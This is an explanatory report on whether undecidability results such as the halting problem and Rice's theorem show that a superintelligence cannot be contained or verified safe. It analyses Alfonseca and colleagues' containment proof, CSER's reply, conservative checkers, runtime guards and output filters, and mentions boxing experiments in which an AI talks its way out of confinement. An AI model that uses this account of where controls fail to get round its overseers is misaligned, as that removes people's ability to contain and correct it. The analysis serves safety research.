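# Impossibility results as arguments against building advanced AI

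## How does a theorem become an argument against building advanced AI?

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of requirements under stated assumptions. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for combining people's rankings satisfies all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can work out what every computer program will eventually do. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty such results, proven and conjectured, that they consider relevant to artificial intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners argue that such results rule out any guarantee that an advanced AI system will be safe, and that people should therefore not build one.

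The argument has four steps:

1. A theorem: no algorithm can do a certain job, such as sorting all programs into safe and unsafe.
2. A linking assumption: real AI systems, or the ones that developers are likely to build, meet the theorem's conditions.
3. A conclusion about safety: nobody can guarantee that such a system is safe.
4. A practical conclusion: nobody should build it.

Each step can fail independently of the others. First, the supposed theorem may lack a proof. In a table, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the claim that advanced AI cannot explain its decisions as unproven, and the claim that AI is uncontrollable as having a non-rigorous proof that holds under degenerate conditions. Roman Yampolskiy is the best-known defender of the full argument, so these entries deserve some credence.

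The linking assumption may not hold for real systems. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field) must be able to run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, says that engineers could in principle build one that cannot run every program.

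A theorem can show that no safety method works for every system without showing that none works for a particular system. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The conclusion that advanced AI shouldn't be built also needs a premise that no theorem supplies, about how much risk is acceptable and what the alternatives are. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that the same confidence carries over to superintelligence, but they never say that nobody should build one.

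A flawed step in the argument does not mean that advanced AI is safe. CSER, for example, rejects the argument from computability but still considers the practical unpredictability of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

A proof that no algorithm can do something needs an exact definition of an algorithm. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave one by breaking down the work of a person calculating with pencil and paper into its smallest steps. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. A fixed table determines, from that symbol and the current state alone, what the machine writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first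 example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

Turing argued that such machines can carry out any calculation that a person could do by rote. He also showed how to write a machine's table as a string of symbols, and he designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and computes what that machine would compute. A modern computer is universal in the same way, except that its memory is finite. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Since one program can be the input of another, one could try to write a program that inspects other programs and predicts what they will do.

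The halting problem is the simplest request of this sort: given a program and an input, does the program ever stop? Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, proves in a few lines that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Suppose that somebody had written a program $D$ that always finishes and always reports correctly whether program $p$ stops on input $x$. Then it would be easy to write another program, $H$. Given the text of a program $x$, $H$ asks $D$ whether $x$ stops when it receives its own text as input. If $D$ answers yes, $H$ goes into an endless loop. If $D$ answers no, $H$ stops at once. So:

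$$H \text{ stops on } x \iff x \text{ does not stop on } x.$$

When $H$ runs on its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction. Anyone who had $D$ could write $H$ by adding a few lines of code, so $D$ cannot exist.

Turing's own proof was different, and he never used the word "halting". He considered machines that print digits forever, and imagined one that tests every machine in turn to see whether it does this and copies a digit from each one that passes. This machine would get stuck when it reached its own number, because it would have to copy a digit it had not yet worked out. Turing then proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. The result bears on AI safety because "prints a 0" can be replaced with "takes a forbidden action".

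If a program stops, anyone can find that out by running it and waiting, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never stop. Likewise, a forbidden action can be seen once it has happened. A safety guarantee has to establish that the action will never happen, and no general method can do that in every case where it is true.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to almost every property of what programs compute. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program has it.

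A property of what programs compute depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is one example. The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than a thousand lines", which anyone can decide by counting. It also doesn't cover "stops within a thousand steps on input 7", because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, and one can decide this property by running the program for a thousand steps. Alfonseca and colleagues put the theorem too loosely when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, since having exactly five states is a non-trivial property that anyone can decide by counting the states.

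To see why the theorem holds, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether program $a$ stops on input $i$, we could then write a new program that takes a number $n$, runs $a$ on $i$, and then returns $n^2$. If $a$ stops on $i$, the new program squares its input. If not, it never returns anything. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so it cannot exist. Much the same argument works for other properties, and Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to harm.

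The theorem is also about methods that must work for all programs. Right after stating his result in plain words, Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Four questions about safety

The question "Can anyone verify that an AI system is safe?" has at least four meanings, and people who argue about the theorems often switch between them without noticing.

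The question may be whether one algorithm can sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. If safety is a property of what programs compute, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can.

The question may be whether one particular program is safe on every input. Undecidability does not apply to that question. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. A single question cannot be undecidable in this sense because, as Poonen explains, some algorithm outputs the correct answer. One program prints "yes" and another prints "no", so one of them is right, even if nobody knows which.

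Determining whether a particular program is safe can require solving an open mathematical problem. Suppose a program receives an even number greater than 2, looks for two prime numbers that add up to it, and does something harmful if there are none. It is safe on every input if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is true. Even a very small program can be this hard to analyze. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Turing machine needs only 25 states to stop if and only if the conjecture is false.

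Undecidability can also arise with a single machine when its inputs vary. A universal machine has infinitely many possible inputs, and no algorithm can determine for every one whether the machine stops, because the inputs can describe any program. This is why it matters so much whether an AI system must be able to run arbitrary programs.

A narrower question is whether a program will do harm on a given input within, say, a billion steps. One can always find out by running the program in isolation for that many steps and checking what it does. The Goldbach program, for example, needs only a finite search to check any one even number. The obstacles are the computation required and that nobody knows beforehand which inputs a system will receive in use.

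The last meaning is whether a proof exists that this program is safe, which depends on the axioms allowed. Logicians call a single statement "undecidable" if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Poonen distinguishes this use of the word from the first, and this report calls such statements unprovable or independent instead. He also shows how the two uses are connected. Suppose a program can list the axioms, and whatever they prove about a family of questions is correct. If the axioms settled every question in the family, an algorithm could answer each one by searching through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the question. So if the family is undecidable, the axioms leave some of its questions unsettled, and in fact infinitely many.

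One example is a 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. The machine still either halts or runs forever, and a stronger set of axioms may prove which.

Mathematicians have shown on a large scale that individual cases of a problem can be solved even when no algorithm solves them all. The Busy Beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that an $n$-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take on a blank tape before it stops. No algorithm computes $S(n)$ for all $n$, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of $S(5)$. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the unfinished five-state case to convey how hard containment would be. In 2024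 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, completed a computer-checked proof that $S(5) = 47{,}176{,}870$. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Thirteen needed individual proofs, including one that falls into a loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

This is good evidence that individual members of an undecidable family can still be open to proof, though not that the proofs are easy to find. Five-state machines are tiny, yet the work took decades, and the group already knows of six-state machines that it believes are mathematically hard. Turing foresaw this pattern in 1936. He wrote that, as far as he knew, one might obtain any given number of answers, but going further would eventually require "an essentially new method".

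### Sound and complete checkers

A safety checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, though it may reject safe ones. It is complete if it passes every safe system, though it may also pass unsafe ones. Suppose that the only danger is deleting files, and that the programming language has exactly one instruction for doing so. Program A adds two numbers, program B contains the delete instruction in code that never runs, and program C deletes a file.

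| Checker | A | B | C | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | rejects | rejects | rejects | yes | no |
| Passes everything | passes | passes | passes | no | yes |
| Rejects any code that contains the delete instruction | passes | rejects | rejects | yes | no |

The checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. The one that looks for the delete instruction is also sound, and people could work with it, though they would have to rewrite program B.

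The theorems rule out a checker that is both sound and complete over all programs. A sound checker for "never takes the forbidden action" must fail to pass infinitely many safe programs, however long it runs. But the theorems do not rule out a sound checker that passes every program people actually want.

The Busy Beaver group relied on checkers of this kind. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka et al., 2025) describes programs that answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. To show that a machine never stops, most of the deciders in the final proof look for a set of configurations (a configuration is the machine's state, its position and the contents of its tape) that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and is closed, meaning that every move from a configuration in the set leads to another in the set. The set may be much larger than the set of configurations the machine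 visits. This makes it easier to describe, but it is also why the method sometimes fails on a machine that runs for ever. One technique of this type settled slightly more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that a separate test for loops did not catch. We cannot infer a rate for neural networks from this, but the theorem plainly did not stop the method from being useful.

### From Turing to the confinement debate

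The theorems were first proved for reasons unrelated to AI. Turing wanted to answer David Hilbert's question whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable, and Rice was working on the theory of computable functions. By the 1960s programmers commonly knew the halting result, and Strachey (1965) called it folklore in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had explained one to him in a railway carriage in 1953. The theorems became linked to AI safety through a debate about whether people could keep a very capable AI system confined in a sealed environment, or "box", and learn from it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments in 2002 suggested that such a system might talk its way out. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined systems that only answer questions,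 and in 2012 Yampolskiy proposed restricting the answers to yes or no, while holding that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the wider problem of control to a large readership in 2014. Alfonseca and colleagues had a first version of their paper by 2016 at the latest. When the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in January 2021, many press accounts presented it, to CSER's dismay, as proof that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences.

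## Does the halting problem show that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that the halting problem shows a superintelligence cannot be contained. Their half-page proof is correct, so the dispute is about what it applies to. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to machine ethics, but cautioned that an algorithm may still answer correctly for some programs and inputs.

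The claim also became narrower. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that containment is impossible in principle. In the version that passed peer review in 2021, they kept the theorem but changed "containment" to "total containment", and added that the halting theorem does not stop anyone from predicting that some programs halt.

### The proof

The paper models a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The function Harm($R$, $D$) returns TRUE if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control($R$, $D$), calls Harm, blocks the run if the answer is TRUE, and allows it otherwise. The containment problem is to compute Control.

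To show that nobody can write Harm, the authors construct a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine $T$ together with an input $I$ for that machine, and it has two lines:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

The first line can't hurt anyone, they reason, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. The second line runs only if the first one finishes. So:

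$$\text{HaltHarm harms humans on input } (T, I) \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

An algorithm that computed Harm could take HaltHarm and the pair $(T, I)$ as input and determine whether $T$ halts on $I$. That would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists, which is Theorem 1 of the paper.

The argument does not depend on harm or intelligence. The second line of HaltHarm could do almost anything, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, and the program itself is not intelligent.

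The paper relies on Assumption 2 to extend its argument from programs in general to superintelligence. According to the paper, a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and its possible inputs must include everything that a universal machine can run, because the program and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. The program's language must also contain at least one operation that harms humans. Corollary 3 then states that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

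Alfonseca and colleagues think this universality is hard to avoid. In their view, a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, while formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a specification) works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. But a Turing-complete language doesn't make every program written in it universal. A program that adds two numbers, for example, is no harder to check when it is written in such a language.

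If Control has to work for every program, Corollary 3 follows from Theorem 1 without any assumption about superintelligence. One could submit any program and input, see whether Control lets it run, and so learn the value of Harm. But nobody needs to contain every possible program. Even Yampolskiy, who believes that humans cannot control advanced AI, says in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs". The result would matter much more if it held for one particular superintelligent machine, with only the inputs varying, which Assumption 2 is supposed to ensure.

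The paper also includes a side claim that people might not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because Rice's theorem also makes it undecidable whether a program displays superintelligence. But examiners don't need a test that works for all programs to notice that a particular machine outperforms every expert they can find.

### Exact and conservative containment

The paper defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem depends on the requirement to allow other actions, because without it a trivial controller that blocks everything would suffice. The paper discusses locking a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but objects that people would then forgo its benefits. Theorem 1 therefore rules out exact containment, which requires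 a checker that is both sound and complete. It does not rule out conservative containment, in which a sound checker also blocks some harmless runs.

A conservative controller could easily contain HaltHarm itself by refusing, as with the delete instruction, to run any program whose text contains a call to HarmHumans(). The only harmless HaltHarm runs this would block are those in which $T$ runs forever, so little would be lost.

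With a useful system the loss might be much greater, but the theorem doesn't show how great. A sound controller has to block some harmless runs, and these could include everything people want from the machine or none of it. Alfonseca and colleagues expect a large loss because they doubt that any restricted class of programs could handle the hardest problems. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering, and they don't prove it.

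Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, studies checkers of this sort for halting. Like the Busy Beaver group's deciders, his "three-way testers" answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and a "yes" or "no" is always correct. Every tester has infinitely many hard instances, on which it answers "I don't know". But no instance is hard for all testers, because any tester can be given an extra line of code containing the correct answer for that instance. Somebody would have to know the answer to write the line, so this shows only that the better tester exists.

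The paper's definition is also demanding because it requires Control to decide before the run begins. Suppose instead that a guard monitors HaltHarm as it runs and stops it when the next instruction is HarmHumans(). The guard lets $T$ run and, if $T$ halts, stops the program before the second line. This prevents harm without interrupting any harmless run or predicting whether $T$ will halt. It doesn't meet the paper's definition, since a harmful run can start, but it is what people would want from containment.

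The guard has an easy job because the paper labels the harmful action, but real actions come with no such label. An email or an order for chemicals may do harm months later through a chain of other events, which the guard would have to foresee before letting the action through. This may well be the harder obstacle to containing a superintelligence, but it doesn't come from the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues set it aside at the start by supposing that people could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language.

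### Is a small error rate the best available?

The 2021 version adds that, since nobody can solve the containment problem exactly, the best case in practice is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This claim is partly too pessimistic and partly too optimistic.

It is too pessimistic because it lumps together two kinds of error. Passing a harmful run could be a catastrophe, while blocking a harmless one loses only the benefit of that run. By the theorem, a controller for all programs must make some errors, but none of them has to be of the catastrophic kind. Valmari shows that if a three-way tester's "I don't know" is changed to "yes, it halts", the new tester is right about every program that halts and errs only on programs that run forever. For HaltHarm, halting means harm, so no harmful run gets through.

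The words "arbitrarily small" are optimistic. *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, 2005), one of the two works cited for the possibility of approximate solutions, deals with "dense" programming systems, in which, for every program, at least some fixed share of all sufficiently long programs compute the same function. Köhler and colleagues prove that in such a system there is a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every algorithm for the halting problem gets at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the instances wrong at infinitely many program sizes. The same $\varepsilon$ holds for all algorithms, so a better algorithm cannot get below it at every size. They also prove that for any target error rate above zero, some algorithm gets below it, but again only at infinitely many sizes. So their results show that the error rate can be made arbitrarily small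 at some program sizes, but not at all of them.

Both numbers are shares of all possible programs and inputs, most of which nobody would ever write, so neither is the probability that a given AI system will do harm. Valmari illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++, in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Since nearly all programs in this language halt immediately, a tester that only looks at the spaces has a failure rate that shrinks towards zero as programs get longer, even though it is useless for every program that does anything interesting.

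### Does containment require simulation?

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program. They reason that the check must not itself harm anyone, so it has to run in isolation from the world. In the abstract, they present this as the main obstacle, writing that strict containment requires simulations that are impossible in theory and in practice.

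The theorem doesn't depend on this claim, since the proof rules out every algorithm for Harm, whether or not it simulates anything. The claim is also false, because one can check a program safely by reading it instead of running it. A text search that finds no call to HarmHumans() is enough if the program has no other way to do harm and cannot alter its own code.

Simulation is a poor way to establish safety, since no amount of waiting shows that a program will never do harm. The five-state Busy Beaver proof illustrates this. According to Blanchard and colleagues, 48,379,894 of the machines it had to examine halt, which running them is enough to show. The other 133,005,895 never halt, so simulation alone could not have settled them. For about 127 million of these, a program ran the machine for a limited number of steps, found that it had begun to repeat itself, sometimes shifted along the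 tape, and applied a theorem showing that such repetition continues forever. For about six million more, another program found a set of configurations that the machine never leaves and that contains no halting configuration. The rest needed more elaborate arguments, but none needed an endless simulation.

### The reply from Cambridge and the best answer to it

CSER replied on 25 February 2021, the month after the paper appeared in the journal. Its first example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can predict. CSER says that engineers deal with particular programs and have proved important things about some of them, for instance that an operating system is correctly implemented. It adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and that engineers can write code to be easier to verify.

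This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the theorem makes safety research pointless. It doesn't refute the paper, though, because HaltHarm is also a particular program. It is two lines long and easy to read, yet no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. Its inputs, like those of a universal machine, can encode any instance of the halting problem, and a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world would also receive extremely varied inputs. CSER's sketch of the proof obscures the fact that the result holds for a single fixed program, because it writes the program under test into the code that calls the unsafe function and so needs a new program for each test. Alfonseca and colleagues keep HaltHarm fixed and vary only $T$ and $I$.

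CSER's case therefore rests on its other argument, that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER points out that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and that a system that ran programs indiscriminately would hardly count as superintelligent. A sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that people could in principle carry out any program by hand, but hardly anyone would call them "unpredictable in principle", since they have reasons for the calculations they choose.

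Even if developers do build a universal machine, undecidability does not follow from Assumption 2 as it stands. For example, a server could simulate any Turing machine that users send it and show the result on a screen. Its programming language could include HarmHumans(), but its program would never call it. This server would satisfy the assumption because it can simulate a universal machine, accepts every input that such a machine can run, and has the harmful operation in its language. Yet it would harm nobody on any input, so the function Harm for this server is a one-line program that always returns FALSE.

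For the argument to work with a single machine $R$, there must be a mechanical way to turn every pair $(T, I)$ into an input $f(T, I)$ for $R$ such that:

$$R \text{ harms humans on } f(T, I) \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

The argument requires that someone can get the machine to run any program, without a time limit, and to do harm if and only if that program finishes. A perfectly obedient machine meets this condition, because a user can tell it to run a program and attack someone when the program ends. A machine that never harms anyone, whatever its input, does not meet it, even if it can run every program. So the argument assumes a machine that does harm on some inputs, and proves that no algorithm can correctly sort all of that machine's inputs into harmful and harmless. It gives no reason to believe that every superintelligence would be such a machine. It also assumes unlimited time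 and memory, which no physical computer has.

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, applies the proof to language models. It imagines an "alignment oracle" that can tell whether a language model will ever output a sentence advocating violence. It then describes a model that simulates a Turing machine, outputs one harmless sentence for each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts. An oracle that handled this model for every Turing machine would solve the halting problem. The post says it would be "nontrivial" to get this behaviour from an existing language model, and uses a purpose-built one instead. It therefore proves that no oracle works for all possible models, but leaves open whether anyone could put an ordinary chatbot into the required state. The post also says that most alignment researchers don't aim for an AI that never misbehaves under any circumstances,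 and calls that goal a "straw man".

The required condition is still plausible. Developers want agents that run code for users and act on the results, and the more an agent does whatever users ask, the closer it comes to the obedient machine. For such an agent, exact prediction over all inputs may be impossible. But a developer could limit how long a program may run, or have someone approve the action that follows it. Both measures would block some harmless runs, though few users would miss those runs.

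CSER's reply has its own weakness, which has little to do with computability. It assumes that engineers write the programs and can choose to make them transparent. But developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point when they say that machine learning makes it harder to assume anything about how a superintelligence would eventually behave.

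### The busy beaver example

To show how hard containment would be in practice, the paper replaces the task of preventing harm with the simpler one of preventing a program from being a busy beaver. It defines a busy beaver as an $n$-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves the largest possible number of non-blank symbols. In 2021 mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for fewer than five states. The five-state record holder left 4,098 symbols, but nobody had been able to prove that about 40 other machines run forever. The paper suggests that if such small machines are this hard to analyze, a superintelligence with an arbitrarily large number of states should be harder still.

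The figure of about 40 comes from a list of 43 machines that Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known as Skelet, published in 2003. The bbchallenge collaboration, which proved the five-state value in 2024, resolved all of them. Besides establishing the maximum number of steps, the proof shows that no five-state machine that halts leaves more than 4,098 symbols. The *BB(5)* page on the group's wiki lists two machines that reach this number, counting machines that differ only by a relabelling as one. So the paper's question, whether a given machine is a busy beaver, now has a proven answer for every five-state machine.

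The result took a lot of work. Blanchard and colleagues report that the computer-checked proof for one machine on Georgiev's list, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. After academic review, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted the paper on the result for its 2026 meeting, according to bbchallenge's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

The episode shows that a case being unsolved is weak evidence that it is unsolvable, but it does not affect the general theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the problem may be decidable for any given $n$, but that the complexity of the algorithm that decides it must grow without bound as $n$ increases. The proof for five states is fully consistent with this, and the methods used in it have not settled the case of six states.

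One obstacle at six states is a machine called Antihydra, which in effect plays a simple number game. Start with 8. If the current number $x$ is even, replace it with $3x/2$, and if it is odd, replace it with $(3x-1)/2$. The first few numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27 and 40. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues give a probabilistic estimate of about $10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$ for the chance of this, so hardly anyone expects the machine to halt. But nobody has a proof, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has been unsolved for decades. Blanchard and colleagues predict, half-jokingly, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, and they acknowledge that earlier predictions of this kind were wrong. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, 1,303 machines remained undecided on 30 October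 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once, down from 1,214 in February. AI tools have contributed a good deal to the recent progress.

Antihydra also counts against CSER's remark that unpredictable programs take deliberate effort. Nobody designed it; the group found it while going through all six-state machines, of which there are about 33 billion after removing obvious duplicates. Programs that are very hard to analyze can therefore arise by accident, though they are very rare among machines of this size.

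It is doubtful that any of this reveals much about containing a superintelligence. The comparison is based on size, which is a poor measure of difficulty. A Turing machine that prints a million fixed symbols and stops needs many states, yet its behaviour is obvious, while Antihydra has only six states and nobody knows whether it halts. The Busy Beaver group also had to settle every machine of a given size, whereas developers can choose which machine to build and discard designs they cannot analyze. In other ways the group's task was easier, because its machines all start on a blank tape and "halts" has an exact definition. A superintelligence would face inputs that nobody can list in advance, and nobody has an exact definition of harm.

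### Smartphones and practical safety

Alfonseca and colleagues are far more cautious in their discussion section than in their title. They write that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain reaction that ends with the transmission of missile launch codes and a nuclear war. Yet people use their phones every day, and this has never happened. Although no general method can predict what programs will do, people are confident "for all practical purposes" that they aren't in one of the troublesome cases.

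This concession damages the argument more than the paper seems to acknowledge. A smartphone is a universal machine in the same sense as the paper's superintelligence, limited only by its memory, so Theorem 1 applies to both equally or to neither. If phones are safe enough to use, then undecidability alone cannot make a superintelligence too dangerous to use. The difference has to come from something else, such as the superintelligence's ability to learn, its access to the world, or goals that humans don't understand. The paper largely accepts this. It says that it is not obvious whether "practical safety" extends to superintelligence, and that computability theory "cannot answer this question". It still maintains that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that the catastrophic risk from another is zero.

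The comparison between a superintelligence and a phone can't be taken for granted. People trust their phones because they have opened apps billions of times and no app has started a war. No such record exists for a superintelligence, and collecting one would be unsafe if a single failure could be catastrophic.

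## Can a system be designed so that undecidability does not apply to it?

Without a safety record like that of phones, people would need some other reason to trust a superintelligence, such as a proof that its design is safe. The undecidability theorems only rule out a method that works for all programs, so developers could try to build a kind of program that some method can check.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose such a design in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They would build AI from a finite set of operations that people have proved aligned, and require that it always halts. An "aligned" system, in their sense, implements the objective its designers intended. The 2024 preprint had a more modest title, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*,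 which fits the content better. In both versions they concede that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

### Building from parts that always halt

Melo and colleagues assume there is already a judge function $J$ that takes an input $i$ and an output $o$ and returns TRUE if the output is acceptable. A model $M$ is aligned if $J(i, M(i))$ is TRUE for every input $i$. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every $M$ whether it is aligned.

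Their alternative is to start with a few models that have the desired property and a few operations that preserve it. Any system that engineers build from these models using finitely many of the operations also has the property. This gives infinitely many provably aligned systems, though it leaves out many other aligned ones.

The method works well for halting. A standard neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Each of these takes finite time, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. Alignment is harder, because parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A program that reads private files and a program that posts text on a public website could each be harmless until someone connects them. The preprint *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reports more generally that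 agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. Melo and colleagues leave finding a set of operations that preserves alignment in a language model to future work.

They do give a guarantee of another kind, which comes from a filter. The system computes its output, $J$ checks it, and if $J$ returns FALSE the system releases a default output $o^+$ that $J$ accepts:

$$M'(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = \text{TRUE} \\ o^+ & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

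For any $M$ and $J$ that always finish, the filtered system $M'$ satisfies $J$ on every input. Nobody needs to understand $M$ or predict what it will do.

The guarantee is useful only to the extent that $J$ captures what people want. Writing such a function is the problem of outer alignment, which the paper sets aside. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a self-driving car on a motorway may have no harmless default.

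The judge $J$ can also face an undecidable problem. Suppose the output is a program that a user will run. A judge that accepted exactly the harmless programs would solve the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved unsolvable, so nobody can write one. A conservative judge is still possible, such as one that accepts only programs in a very limited language. A guarantee about the model doesn't extend to the programs it writes, because a model that always halts can write programs that don't.

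Melo and colleagues also claim that once halting is decidable, other properties such as alignment become decidable, but this requires a further condition. For any Turing machine $T$, consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs $T$ for $n$ steps, and produces a forbidden output if $T$ has stopped by then and a harmless one if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input if and only if $T$ runs forever. So no algorithm can sort all such programs into safe and unsafe.

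The claim becomes true if one fixed limit applies to all inputs. A program that always stops within $N$ steps can read at most $N$ symbols of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. The neural network in the paper's example has such a limit because it takes inputs of exactly $L$ bits, so there are only $2^L$ possible inputs. For agents that act in a loop, the paper suggests a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, which also sets a fixed limit.

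Another of the paper's suggestions is to give the system a utility function $U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$, where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. A system that maximizes $U$ would have a reason to stop. This is weaker than using a counter, which works regardless of the system's goals, because a trained system may not maximize the function its developers wrote down. That failure of inner alignment is the problem the paper addresses.

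### Trained and written programs

CSER's advice to write transparent code may not help with trained systems. Some people go further and argue that nobody can prove a trained model safe, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually and Rice's theorem rules out a method for proving things about arbitrary programs. In their view, only software that engineers write with proof in mind from the start could be safe. Melo and colleagues similarly say that alignment should come from a system's architecture and not from checks on a finished model.

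Rice's theorem doesn't support this distinction. It is about the set of all programs, however they were made, and a trained network is one particular program. A network is easier to analyze than most written software in one respect, since a single pass through it always takes a fixed number of operations. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a finite set of programs, and the networks with a given architecture form a finite set because each has a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits.

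Someone who writes a sorting program knows why each line is there and can turn that knowledge into a proof. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well on examples, and leaves no record of why the result works. Anyone who wants a proof has to find structure in the weights afterwards, and there may not be a short proof to find. This is a serious practical obstacle and probably the best reason to doubt that CSER's reply applies to current models, but it does not follow from the theorems.

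Some guarantees, such as halting, survive training because they don't depend on the weights. Melo and colleagues give another example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The training labels are all 0 or 1, but the network may still output 1.7 for a new picture. If engineers add a final step that clips the output to between 0 and 1, it stays in that range whatever the weights are. Engineers cannot guarantee "never deceives the user" in this way unless somebody first writes a judge function for deception.

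### When a language model becomes a general computer

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. One pass over a bounded context always ends. To write a longer text, the model adds each new token to the context and runs again, and this loop could go on forever.

Even so, if the context has a maximum length, the model is not a general computer. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) notes that a deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Because there are only finitely many possible contexts, a model that never stops must eventually return to an earlier context and then repeat the same steps forever. It is therefore always possible in principle to find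 out whether the model stops.

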